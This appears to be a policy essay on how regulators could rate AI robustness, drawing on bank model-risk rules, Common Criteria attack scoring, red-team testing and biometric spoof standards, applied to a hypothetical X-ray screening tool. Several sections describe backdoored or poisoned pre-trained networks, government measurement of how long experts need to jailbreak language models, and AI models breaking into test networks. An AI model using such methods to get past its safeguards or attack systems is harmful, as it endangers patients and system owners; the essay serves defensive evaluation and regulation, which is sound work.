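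Harker (2026) argued in September, in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, that examiners already had some suitable tools. In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for "super intelligence", its new name for AI. The framework deals mainly with the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance excludes. Its main principle is that controls could be stricter when failure or misuse could do more harm, however simple the technology. A basic program that can make payments may be more dangerous than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

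Under this framework, which is not enforceable, a bank may record what a system is for, what it must not do, which data it can access and when a person has to step in. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) adds that the amount of human review may depend on the consequences of a decision and how many decisions the system makes. The OCC also suggests treating an agent's permissions as part of what an attacker could exploit.

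Britain applies the same model risk principles to machine learning as to other models. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set them out in *SS1/23* (2023), which took effect in May 2024 and covers every type of model that informs business decisions, including models bought from outside. Regulation Tomorrow's *PRA publishes policy statement PS6/23* (2023) lists the five principles, the last of which concerns "model risk mitigants", such as restrictions on a model that performs badly. Deloitte's *From principle to practice* points out that the principles are harder to apply to models that recalibrate themselves often, because reviewers may be examining a version that the bank has already replaced.

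Canada's banking supervisor, OSFI, went further in *Guideline E-23* (2025), which takes effect on 1 May 2027. The previous version covered only models that produce quantitative estimates. The new one covers any model that "processes input data to generate results", as the law firm DWW explains, and names AI and machine learning. A chatbot that American agencies leave outside their guidance would therefore need a risk rating in Canada.

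The European Central Bank has narrower but stronger powers. Its guide to internal models covers the models that banks use to calculate their capital, which they need the supervisor's permission to use. The July 2025 revision added a section on machine learning. Banks should be able to explain these models adequately, and better performance should justify the added complexity. These expectations help guard against error, but a bank can understand a model well and still fail to stop someone from fooling it.

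None of these authorities sets a required level of resistance to attack, and all focus mainly on error. EU supervisors examine banks' defences against intruders separately, partly through exercises in which hired testers attack live systems. Even so, a European bank that builds its own credit-scoring model has an advantage over most providers that must assess themselves under the AI Act, because it probably already employs people whose job is to find fault with its models.

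### A test that is often wrong

Supervisors have a metric for models of trading losses, but a year of results is too short to show reliably whether a bank's model is accurate. A bank that trades shares, bonds and currencies must hold capital against losses, and may calculate the amount with its own model if its supervisor agrees. Each day the model estimates the value at risk, a loss that the bank should exceed on only one day in a hundred. A day with a larger loss is called an exception.

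The Basel Committee, in which central banks and supervisors from many countries agree on common rules, sets out the test in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*. The bank counts its exceptions over 250 trading days, or about a year. If each day is independent and p is the chance of an exception on any one day, the chance of exactly k exceptions is:

P(k) = C(250, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

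C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. For an accurate model, p is 0.01, so the average is 2.5 exceptions a year. The chances of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 exceptions are 8.1%, 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4%, which add up to 89.2%. An accurate model will therefore have five or more exceptions in about 11% of years by chance.

A model whose estimate covers only 97% of days has a 3% chance of an exception each day and averages 7.5 exceptions a year. In about one year in eight (12.8%), it will have four or fewer and look as good as an accurate model. If supervisors rejected every model with five or more exceptions, they would fairly often reject accurate models and accept inaccurate ones. If they instead set the threshold at seven, they would reject only 1.4% of accurate models but accept 37.5% of the 97% models.

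No single cut-off solves this problem, so the Basel Committee uses three zones. It now calls the middle one amber, though many bankers still call it yellow. The probabilities below come from the Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*.

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Accurate model (99%) | 98% model | 97% model | 95% model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 0.5% |
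| Amber | 5 to 9 | 1.70, 1.76, 1.83, 1.88, 1.92 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% | 19.0% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | under 0.1% | 3.0% | 22.1% | 80.5% |

The supervisor applies the multiplier to the bank's own estimate of its risk. Leaving aside other parts of the calculation, a bank with an estimate of €100 million needs €150 million of capital in the green zone, €170 million after five exceptions and €200 million after ten. In the amber zone, the bank can present further information about its model before the supervisor acts. In the red zone, the supervisor may forbid the model.

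The Committee chose increases that should bring the estimate back to roughly 99% coverage. With five exceptions in 250 days, the model appears to cover 98% of days instead of 99%. If profits and losses follow a bell curve, the 99% loss is about 1.13 times the 98% loss, and multiplying 1.50 by 1.13 gives about 1.70. With ten exceptions, coverage appears to be 96%, and the same calculation gives 1.99. Extreme losses are more common in real markets than on a bell curve, so the Committee acknowledges that larger increases may be necessary.

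Graduated consequences limit the damage from a single unlucky year. When an accurate model lands in the amber zone, its bank usually has to hold between 13% and 17% more capital but keeps its permission to use the model. Over many years, the chances in the table still favour better models. If the supervisor always applied the multiplier and never banned a model, the multiplier would average about 1.53 for an accurate model and 1.82 for a 97% model.

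Two further rules are worth copying. If the bank can't calculate its estimate or its result for a day, that day counts as an exception, so missing evidence counts against the bank. And if a single trading desk has more than 12 exceptions in a year, the bank must calculate that desk's capital with the Committee's standard formula, which is cruder but doesn't rely on the bank's model.

A regulator could grade the consequences of an attack test in the same way, but this would correct only part of the problem. The backtest errs in both directions with calculable probabilities, whereas a weak attack can only overstate the model's robustness, so a graduated scale based on robustness scores would consistently be too lenient. The rule on missing evidence helps because, if nobody competent has tried an adaptive attack on the X-ray tool, the regulator can set the limits as though one had succeeded.

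### The approved model at JPMorgan

A bank can also follow the procedure for independent review and still approve a bad model. In early 2012 the Chief Investment Office of JPMorgan Chase, which invested the bank's spare deposits, held large positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. In January the office's value at risk exceeded the bank's limit. Within weeks the bank's model reviewers approved a new way of calculating it, and the reported figure fell from $132 million to $66 million overnight, according to a US Senate subcommittee's 2013 report. The traders then enlarged their positions, and the bank lost at least $6.2 billion on them that year.

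The bank's own task force found that the new model ran on spreadsheets and that staff copied data into them by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which halved a measure of how much prices moved and lowered the reported risk. The reviewers had seen little backtesting. They had also felt pressure to finish quickly, which may have led them to overlook flaws in how the model operated. In May the bank returned to the old model and restated the office's average value at risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

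Osterrieder writes in *Model Risk Governance* that the traders modified the model to reduce reported risk. The task force's account is less simple because it includes a plain mistake in a formula, but the people who asked for the change clearly stood to gain from it. SR 11-7 had been in force for nine months. The reviewers were formally independent and presumably had the skills to check a spreadsheet, so their main weakness was a lack of influence over people who wanted a quick approval.

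As a remedy, the guidance said that a bank changing a model should test the old and new versions side by side against actual results, and reconsider the design if the new one does no better. Running both at JPMorgan would have kept the higher figure visible. Reviewers of the X-ray tool should be most suspicious of an update that makes an awkward result disappear, such as a new version that suddenly resists an attack that worked on the last one. They should repeat the old attack and also design a new one for the changed model.

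Backtesting against market results would eventually have revealed the error. If the old estimate was accurate and the results followed a bell curve, losses would have exceeded the halved estimate on about one day in eight. The fifth exception would have come after about two months, long enough for traders to do a great deal of damage, and the tenth after about four.

### Attackers do not keep trading hours

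An AI regulator can't count on anything similar. A bank sees the market's result at the end of every trading day. Someone who has planted a backdoor in the X-ray tool may wait a year before using it, and even then the clinic may not notice.

Suppose attackers get 50 altered films past the tool in a year, and clinics discover one such case in 50. The chance that clinics discover none is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. If they discovered none, a regulator who counted reported attacks would put the tool in the green zone. The chance of this would be higher if the attackers stopped as soon as anyone became suspicious.

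The calculation behind the Basel zones also treats exceptions as independent. Even in markets they aren't quite independent, because large losses come in clusters, but an attacker can make every failure happen on the same day. A year without attacks is therefore weak evidence about the following year. Once one attack succeeds, other people may copy the method within hours.

Banks also differ from most AI providers in who bears the losses when a model fails. The Federal Reserve and OCC reasoned in 2011 that a bank should assess its models objectively because the bank ultimately bears the losses. When the X-ray tool misses a case of tuberculosis, the patient and their family bear most of the harm. The company's reviewers will therefore have less support from management than a bank's, so the regulator has more reason to require outside reviewers. A small company would probably have to hire them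 anyway. Their contract should give them the complete model and enough time to design their own attacks, and pay them the same fee whether or not the tool passes.

The regulator can create some of the missing results by having radiologists read a random sample of the films that the tool has passed, without knowing the tool's output. Each disagreement counts as an exception. Suppose the company claims that no more than one passed film in 1,000 shows tuberculosis, and radiologists read 1,000 of them. They will find three cases or fewer about 98% of the time if the true rate is one in 1,000, but only about 26% of the time if it is five in 1,000. The regulator could require a larger sample after four cases and suspend the tool after eight.

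This would expose poisoning that makes the tool miss many patients, but not the trick with the healthy friend's film, because the radiologist would agree with the tool.

### Limits for the X-ray tool

Suppose outside reviewers have spent a month on the tool. They can fool the model easily if they have a copy of it. They have found no sign of poisoning, but they could not obtain the publisher's records for the pre-trained network. A bank supervisor would ask which uses are tolerable if the network has been poisoned, instead of asking the company to prove that it hasn't before anyone uses the tool.

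The regulator could begin by narrowing the tool's indications, the purposes and patients for which the company may sell it. It should remove visa medicals first, because applicants have a motive to cheat and some can pay for help. It can keep routine screening in a hospital whose scanners digitally sign their images, since few patients want the tool to miss their disease. The company could still sell the tool for visa medicals if doctors used it only to decide which films to read first, because an altered film would then delay the diagnosis without preventing it.

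Compulsory human reading serves the same purpose as the Committee's standard formula, since it is slower but doesn't depend on the model. The rule has to specify who reads and when, because a doctor who sees the tool's verdict first may simply agree with it. But if the tool can pass nothing without a doctor's reading, it saves little of the doctor's time. In a region without radiologists, the rule would amount to a ban, and patients would go unscreened.

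A cap on the number of films may not be enough on its own to limit the harm from a hidden backdoor or poisoned labels. Suppose clinics screen 20,000 people a month, 1% of them have tuberculosis, and poisoned labels make the tool miss an extra 10% of those cases, or 20 a month. Radiologists read a random 10% of the passed films, so they catch two of the 20. If it takes four such discoveries to convince the company that something is wrong, two months will pass and 36 patients will have gone home untreated.

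With a cap of 5,000 films a month, the tool misses only five extra cases a month, but radiologists catch one every two months. They need eight months to find four, by which time 36 patients have again gone home. The number of patients missed before discovery does not depend on the volume at all. If the company needs k discoveries and radiologists read a share r of the passed films, it is on average:

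missed patients = k · (1 − r) / r

A cap helps only if the regulator also raises the share of passed films that radiologists read. If they read half of the passed films under the cap, they find four extra cases in about seven weeks, and only four patients go home untreated. Half of 5,000 films is 2,500, not much more work than the 2,000 they would read at 10% of 20,000. The calculation ignores films that the radiologists misread and cases that even an unpoisoned tool would miss, so the real figures would be somewhat worse.

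The company should know from the start what would lead the regulator to relax these limits. The regulator might raise the cap after six months without a surplus of missed cases, and gradually lower the share of films that doctors read. It might allow the system to be used for visa medicals again once clinics check identities and every scanner signs its images. It should not relax the limits on the pre-trained network just because time has passed, since a dormant backdoor would not show up in six months of ordinary results. To have those limits relaxed, the company would have to obtain the publisher's records or retrain from a network whose history it knows.

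European law provides part of the necessary power. Under the Medical Device Regulation, a notified body may restrict a device's intended purpose to certain groups of patients. A monthly cap doesn't fit that wording easily, so the company would probably have to write it into its own instructions for use, which the AI Act obliges clinics to follow. The provider of a hiring tool does its own assessment, so it would have to hire its own challengers and then accept restrictions that reduce its sales.

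## Rate the effort an attack takes

Anyone who tests an AI system by attacking it has to report how much effort the attack took. A successful attack means little to a regulator who doesn't know whether it took an afternoon or half a year. Security certifiers have for decades rated the effort a skilled attacker needs rather than security itself, because someone with enough time and money can break almost any product. They then compare that effort with the effort likely attackers would make. Safes are rated in much the same way. A safe with the American rating TL-30 has withstood 30 minutes of work with hand and power tools.

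Rating effort suits adversarial robustness because nobody has to prove that no attack exists. It also allows different systems to be compared on a common scale. A month of an expert's work means much the same for an X-ray reader as for a hiring tool, whereas it makes little sense to compare the robust accuracy of one with the attack success rate of the other. And a rating can cover the whole system, since an attacker has to get past the login and the signature check as well as the model.

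### Points for an attack

The best-developed method for rating an attack's effort comes from the Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls. Under the standard's evaluation manual, Common Criteria (2022), evaluators give each attack points for five factors, and the total is its attack potential. Nearly all new evaluations have had to use the 2022 edition since July 2024, according to atsec's *CC 2022 Transition* (2024).

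| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find the weakness and carry out the attack | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4, two months 7, rising to 19 for more than six months |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Access to the product | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
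| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 |

"Restricted" knowledge is the kind a company shares under a confidentiality agreement. Access is "easy" if the attacker needs less than a day with the product and fewer than ten copies of it.

The company chooses one of five levels of resistance. Evaluators then study the design, list possible attacks, estimate a score for each and test those that need it. The product fails if any attack succeeds with a score too low for the chosen level. Common Criteria gives the example of a company that aims for level 5 and fails because an attack with a score of 21 points succeeds.

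| Score of the successful attack | Effort required | Levels the product still meets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | Basic | None |
| 10 to 13 | Enhanced-Basic | 1 and 2 |
| 14 to 19 | Moderate | 1 to 3 |
| 20 to 24 | High | 1 to 4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | All five |

Suppose an expert spends a month learning to fool an image classifier like the one in the X-ray tool. They use an ordinary computer, some restricted technical details and a few hours with the tool. The attack scores 4 for time, 6 for expertise, 3 for knowledge, 1 for access and 0 for equipment. The total is 14, so the attack takes "Moderate" effort and the tool still meets levels 1 to 3.

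Suppose somebody publishes a program that automates the expert's work, so that a proficient user can carry out the attack in a day. The time score falls to 0 and the expertise score to 3, which brings the total to 7. That puts the attack in the lowest band, and the tool under attack fails every level even though its code hasn't changed. This lower score may already be realistic for an undefended model, because attack packages such as AutoAttack are free and need no tuning.

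The points are rough. If the expert had needed two weeks instead of a month, the total would have been 12 and the tool would not have reached level 3. Common Criteria says the values are "not mathematically proven" and lets certifiers adjust them to the technology. There is no agreed adjustment for trained models yet.

A clumsy evaluator will overstate the effort an attack takes, just as testing with a weak attack overstates robust accuracy. The manual provides some protection by requiring evaluators to document each test so that another evaluator could repeat it, and to report how much effort they spent. From level 3 upwards, they must also search conference papers and university theses, where most attacks on AI models first appear. A regulator therefore has some evidence of how hard the evaluators tried.

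### How certifiers and carmakers use the score

The EUCC, the EU's first cybersecurity certification scheme, is based on the Common Criteria and has applied since February 2025. A "substantial" certificate requires level 1 or 2, and a "high" one requires level 3, 4 or 5. On this part of the evaluation alone, the expert's 14-point attack would leave the X-ray tool eligible for a "high" certificate, while the 7-point version would rule out any certificate. If someone finds a weakness after certification, the certificate holder must analyse its effects and, where applicable, recalculate the attack potential. Under Article 42(2) of the AI Act, a certificate from such a scheme can count towards compliance with Article 15, but only for the attacks it covers.

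Carmakers use almost the same points in the threat analysis that supports approval under Regulation 155. In the example table in ISO/SAE 21434, an attack's feasibility is high at 0 to 13 points, medium at 14 to 19, low at 20 to 24 and very low at 25 or more. The attack that took an expert a month would be rated medium, and the automated version high. The carmaker then combines the feasibility rating with the harm the attack could do, which the Common Criteria score leaves out.

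A full evaluation is expensive for a small company. iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022) summarises a 2022 European standard that cuts the cost by fixing the evaluators' time in advance. The standard defines the skills they need, estimates the work for each task and includes a method for calculating attack potential. The result is easy to understand because it shows what people with specified skills achieved in a set number of days attacking the product.

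### Attacking a bank without warning its staff

Certifiers usually test a product in a laboratory. Banking supervisors also want to know what a capable attacker could do to a working bank, including its staff and procedures. In 2018 the European Central Bank and the EU's national central banks introduced TIBER-EU, a common method for testing this. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, makes these tests compulsory for the larger banks and other financial firms that the authorities select, normally at least every three years.

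An outside intelligence firm studies who might attack the bank and proposes scenarios. A small control team inside the bank chooses at least three of them, taking account of advice from the authority's test managers. The test managers must approve the resulting report. Testers then attack the live systems for at least 12 weeks without the bank's defenders knowing. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a password, so they can try the later stages. The largest banks must hire outside testers. Other banks may use their own staff but must bring in outsiders for every third test.

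The testers report which steps worked, the defenders report what they noticed, and the two sides go through the attack together. The bank must then produce a plan for repairing the weaknesses. Finally, the authority attests that the bank carried out the test properly, not that the bank is secure. Because nobody passes or fails, a bank gains little from a report without findings and is less tempted to hire weak testers. The lack of a pass or fail result also makes the test a poor basis for deciding whether a product may go on sale, since an authority would still need a rule for which findings are serious enough to stop it.

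### Expert hours for AI safeguards

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has applied the same idea to language models. Its specialists record how long they need to find a universal jailbreak, which gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden requests.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get round the first system's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than 7 hours for the second. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presents this as a roughly 40-fold improvement. AISI had broken every system it had tested, and both jailbreaks worked about equally well once the expert had found them, so a success rate would not have shown the improvement.

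The 40-fold figure describes only these two systems and one type of request. The expert broke the first system using a publicly known weakness, so fixing that weakness alone might have added hours to the attack. AISI also found that the same model could be much easier to break on other subjects, and that safeguards on open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, were broken very quickly. An hours figure therefore has to specify the attacker's goal and access. More capable models were not noticeably harder to attack, and the resources a company had put into its defences mattered more.

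A later comparison, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), measures effort in money. The research organisation FAR.AI estimated what it would cost to jailbreak four models reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimated costs differed more than a hundredfold between models. Its testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000.

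An attack's effort is easier to compare with the attacker's motive when it is rated in money rather than points. A visa applicant is unlikely to pay $14,000 for a clear chest film, but a business that sold altered films to 20 applicants could recover that sum by charging each of them $700. The regulator therefore has to consider how often an attacker could reuse a method as well as what it cost to find.

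### When an attack costs $168

The main objection to effort ratings is that AI is quickly reducing the effort an attack takes. AISI tests this with simulated company networks in which a model has to find its own way to a target. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed one of these. The network was small and weakly defended, and its designers had planted a route for the attack.

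AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a much harder network with stronger controls and no planted attack route. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives medians of 15.4 hours and $168 in model usage for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had spent five months building the network and expected it to last much longer.

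The conditions favoured the models in several ways. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, and nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also reports that a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, although they had no login credentials or internet connection. The network was smaller than most companies' networks, which gives an intruder fewer ways in but less to search. GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or computing power. In a separate evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but left 140 unsolved.

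AISI did not test attacks on image classifiers. The result matters most directly for the X-ray tool's training data, because an intruder who gets into a hospital's network may be able to relabel films. It also weakens the assumption behind the expertise score, because both Astra models formed and tested their own hypotheses and built their own tools, work that earns a human attacker 6 points. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one model that saved time and money by building on a different model's earlier break-in, so a half-repaired system may take less time and money to attack the second time.

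The public version of GPT-6.2 Astra has safeguards, and OpenAI vets people who want fuller access. The Common Criteria table can account for this, because equipment counts as "bespoke" if its distribution is controlled. Suppose a proficient user could fool the X-ray tool in a day, but only with an AI model that its developer restricts in this way. The 7 points for equipment would raise the score from 7 back to 14, and the tool would again meet level 3.

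Those 7 points would disappear once a comparable model became free to download. In one of AISI's older test networks, open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by about seven months, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. A fixed-length test run cost from $1.19 with one open model to about $85 with one closed model, although the cheaper model did not necessarily get as far. AISI cautions that these results don't predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps. Even so, a certifier would be unwise to count on the 7 points for the five years an EUCC certificate can last.

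### Ratings with an expiry date

Defenders of effort ratings can reply that a score should fall when attacks get easier. The mistake is to calculate it once and print it on a certificate valid for years. Regulators could put an expiry date on the rating and require a new test before then.

Certifiers already accept part of this argument. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) advises evaluators to search public databases for weaknesses again before they finish if 30 days or more have passed since their last search. When evaluators assess a product built from certified parts, Common Criteria lets them skip weaknesses that were already public when the part was certified, unless new technology has since made those weaknesses much easier to exploit.

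The expiry date depends on how fast the effort falls. If it halves every six months, an attack that takes an expert 20 working days now would take five a year later, and its time score would drop from 4 points to 1. The 14-point attack on the X-ray tool would then score 11, and the tool would lose level 3 and its "high" certificate. At that rate, even a one-year rating would be too long for a product that had only just reached its level, but a product with a margin of several points could keep its rating for longer.

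Nobody knows the true rate, and progress may come in jumps, as it did between GPT-5.6 Sol and the Astra models. An expiry date therefore needs a second rule that brings the retest forward if someone publishes a much cheaper attack or releases a much stronger model. Cheaper attacks also make retesting cheaper. If a run costs a few hundred dollars, an evaluator can afford to repeat it monthly, at least for the parts of the system that an AI agent can attack on its own.

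Clinics will still be using the tool during a retest, so the regulator could decide in advance what happens if a rating lapses. For example, sales for visa medicals could stop, and radiologists could read a larger share of the films the tool passes.

### Scores for the X-ray tool

A notified body using this approach would ask for a dated score for each attack on the X-ray tool, with the reasoning behind every number. The scores below are invented.

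| Attack | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Access | Equipment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A visa applicant submits a healthy friend's film | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A proficient user alters a film with a free program | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| An employee of one hospital's archive relabels films | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| An expert publishes a doctored pre-trained network that the company downloads | 7 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 16 |

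The easiest attack is the friend's film, which robust accuracy doesn't measure. The company might spend a year making its model resist altered pixels and still have a weakest score of 1. If clinics check patients' identities and the tool accepts only films that the scanner has signed, the evaluators can treat the first two attacks as blocked. They would then score the next easiest attack, such as bribing the scanner's operator.

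The total doesn't include the harm, so the notified body shouldn't require the same score for all four attacks. It should demand a higher score for relabelling than for an altered film, because relabelling could harm far more patients. To reach that score, the company could require two people to approve any change of label, which would make access harder for the employee and force them to find an accomplice.

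Evaluators can test the two poisoning attacks on a copy of the system. They might give a tester the same access as an archive employee, let them relabel films for a week and see whether the company notices before it retrains the tool. This gives a realistic score for future attacks, but the notified body still needs the training records to look for past ones.

The company could also follow the banks' example and arrange an unannounced test at a clinic that has agreed to one. Testers would submit altered and borrowed films under invented patients' names, and at the clinic only the director would know about the test. The report would state which films got through, whether a radiologist's sample caught any, and how long it took anyone to tell the company.

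## Fix tests and thresholds for each use

A notified body that receives a report of which attacks succeeded must still decide how many is too many. Regulators could set that limit before anyone tests a product. For each use, they would specify which attacks to try, how to carry them out and how many may succeed. An AI system that reads X-rays would pass if it met the limits for that use, and regulators would not need a general measure of robustness.

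Crash safety has no general metric either, so laboratories drive a car into a barrier at a set speed and check the readings from the dummies inside. The manufacturer knows what the car must withstand before designing it, and assessors have less room to disagree than they would over an evidence file. Fixed tests might help most with hiring tools, whose providers assess themselves, because a market surveillance authority could later repeat the test and compare the results.

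### Robust in what respect, and against what

Tamponi and colleagues argue that nobody can say whether a system is robust without specifying which aspect of its performance must hold up and against which changes. A video filter for children should let through as little harmful material as possible, even if it blocks some harmless films. A shop may accept false alarms from a system that spots nearly every thief.

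For the X-ray tool, the most important figure is the share of films from people with tuberculosis that it flags. If 1% of the people screened have the disease, a tool that reported every film as clear would miss every case and still be right 99% of the time.

The input changes to test depend on the type of data as well as the use. A tester might add noise or blur to an image, or change characters, words or whole sentences in a text. The model matters too, because some design choices that improve accuracy on ordinary inputs, such as the common training technique batch normalisation, make certain networks easier to attack.

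Tamponi and colleagues compare two published studies of medical image readers. Both use the same general kind of neural network to detect disease, but the researchers tested them very differently:

| | Kidney cancer in tissue slides | Signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Expected problem | Someone manipulates the images | The patients differ from those in the training data |
| Test | Six attack programs, each at three strengths | Train on films from a hospital in Shenzhen, then test on an American collection |
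| Measure | AUROC before and after the attacks, and attack success rate | AUROC on the two collections |

AUROC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Tamponi and colleagues use the comparison to show that small differences in assumptions lead to different tests. The comparison also shows a danger in fixing tests by use. If a standard for chest X-rays had copied the tuberculosis study, it would contain no attacks, and no test would cover the visa applicant's altered film. Whoever writes the list of tests needs a threat model as well as a survey of what researchers usually measure.

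Tamponi and colleagues propose several layers of standards. General standards would set out shared principles and terms for all AI systems. Standards for each field, such as medical imaging, would list the relevant changes, their causes and ways to limit the damage. European standards organisations would also run a repository of current tests and benchmarks, and providers could add new methods and lessons from their own systems.

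The Commission's research centre prefers a few general requirements, with sector-specific additions only where strictly necessary, but also wants the requirements to be clear enough to apply to specific uses. Tamponi and colleagues doubt that one set of standards can do both. They point out that the Commission, in its formal request to the standards organisations, allows specifications for particular uses and expects at least a range of technical options.

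Biometrics already has such layers. ISO/IEC 30107-4, a standard for testing mobile devices against fakes, includes a general profile and one for a particular certification scheme. CEN (2026) has drafted separate requirements for face recognition products.

The repository is the weaker part of the proposal. Providers' contributions would be for information only, so a company that used a newer and better test from the repository would gain no presumption of conformity from it. Someone would also have to keep the repository current. Tamponi and colleagues describe a similar OECD catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI as out of date.

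### Fake faces and fingerprints

The testing of face and fingerprint readers is the best precedent. An attacker may hold up a printed photograph, wear a silicone mask or press a gelatine copy of someone's fingerprint onto the sensor. ISO/IEC 30107-3, an international standard for testing whether devices detect such fakes, treats each method of making a fake as a separate type and calls for rating each type separately (ISO/IEC, 2023).

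The standard's introduction explains why an average can mislead. Suppose testers present ten types of fake 100 times each. One device detects every fake of nine types but none of the tenth, so it detects 90% overall. Another detects 85% of each type. The first device has the better average but is less secure, because attackers who discover the tenth type can get in every time unless something else stops them from using it.

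For security decisions, ISO/IEC therefore recommends using the highest error rate among the types of fake that an attacker of a given ability could make:

error rate = max over types of (fakes accepted ÷ fakes presented)

This figure would overstate how well attackers do if they knew less than the laboratory and picked a fake at random or because it was easy to make. But the worst type is still the safer guide, because attackers may also use fakes that nobody tested. Talluri measured a gap of 23.5 percentage points between the average and the worst case for leading image models under several kinds of change.

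ISO/IEC 30107-3 sets no pass mark, so certification schemes choose their own. The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that certifies ways of logging in without a password, gives detailed limits in *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025). *ISO PAD and FIDO Testing Comparison 2022* (2022) gives the stricter limit that the test laboratory iBeta used for its second level of testing.

| Scheme | Types of fake | Attempts | Fakes the device may accept |
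|---|---|---|---|
| FIDO, login devices, levels 1 and 1+ | 14 | 150 per type | 15% of each type |
| FIDO, login devices, levels 2 and 2+ | 14 | 150 per type | 7% of each type |
| FIDO, remote identity checks by face | 14 | 150 per type | 7% of each type and 4% overall |
| iBeta level 2, fake detection alone (2022) | 5 | 750 in all | 1% |

A limit on accepted fakes needs to be paired with a limit on wrongful rejections, because a device can stop every fake by refusing nearly everyone. ISO/IEC gives the example of a device that accepts no fakes but turns away 65% of its genuine users. The FIDO Alliance therefore also limits wrongful rejections to 5% or 7%, depending on the level.

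Even at its strictest level for login devices, the FIDO Alliance allows up to 7% of fakes to succeed, but only one in 10,000 strangers who don't try to deceive the sensor. A remote identity check may allow five tries. If each fake has a 7% chance of working and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.93⁵, or about 30%. The limit on fakes seems to reflect what manufacturers can achieve as well as what users need. In a presentation, the FIDO Alliance (2025) described detecting fakes as "still not a solved problem".

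The limits and the list of attacks have changed as the technology developed. A 2018 draft let devices accept up to 20% of most types of fake and nearly half of the others. The alliance lowered the limit to 7% in 2020, then added the easier level with a 15% limit in 2021. It added deepfake videos to the list in 2023.

Even so, the FIDO Alliance sets no numerical limit for injection attacks, in which someone bypasses the camera and feeds a false image directly into the software. The manufacturer only has to document its protections, and the laboratory checks the document. This gap matters for the X-ray tool because the visa applicant might upload an altered film in much the same way. According to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*, the Kantara Initiative has added injection attacks to its certification criteria, following a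 revision of American guidelines.

A good error rate would not satisfy a security certifier either. ISO/IEC describes a case in which a device passes the standard tests, but an evaluator then builds a "golden fake" that gets past it repeatedly. The device fails the security evaluation if the fake takes no more effort than the device is supposed to resist. A regulator could follow the same order, first using the fixed list of tests to reject weak products cheaply, then paying experts to attack the rest.

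### What 300 failed attacks prove

Suppose testers try 300 times to get an altered film past the X-ray tool's signature check and fail every time. If each attempt had an independent chance p of succeeding, the chance of 300 failures would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the true success rate is no higher than about 1%. For n failures in n attempts, the bound is:

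highest plausible success rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The FIDO Alliance uses this "Rule of 3" for accidental matches between strangers, but usually accepts 80% confidence, which changes the 3 to 1.61. The same 300 failures then give a bound of about 0.5%, so a limit means little without a confidence level. At 95% confidence, a single success in 300 attempts raises the bound from about 1% to about 1.6%, and testers need about 3,000 failures in a row to show the rate is below 0.1%.

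The attempts must also be independent. If testers make 15 masks and try each 20 times, the 300 attempts may not be independent, because a mask that fails once may fail every time. In the extreme case, where each mask either always works or never does, the 300 attempts provide only as much evidence as 15 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to 18%.

Testing each type of attack separately also takes more work. If the testers divide their 300 attempts equally among ten types and every attempt fails, they have shown that the average success rate is at most about 1%. For any single type they have only 30 failures, so its success rate could still be nearly 10%. They would need 3,000 attempts to show the 1% bound for each type.

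Testers can't draw conclusions about attacks they didn't try, however many attempts they make. The formula treats attempts as a random sample of the attacks the tool will face, but attackers choose whatever works. ISO/IEC estimates that current materials could yield tens of thousands of types of fake fingerprint, and that a proper test would need hundreds of thousands of presentations. Even then, the results wouldn't apply to the next new material.

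### Standards for neural networks

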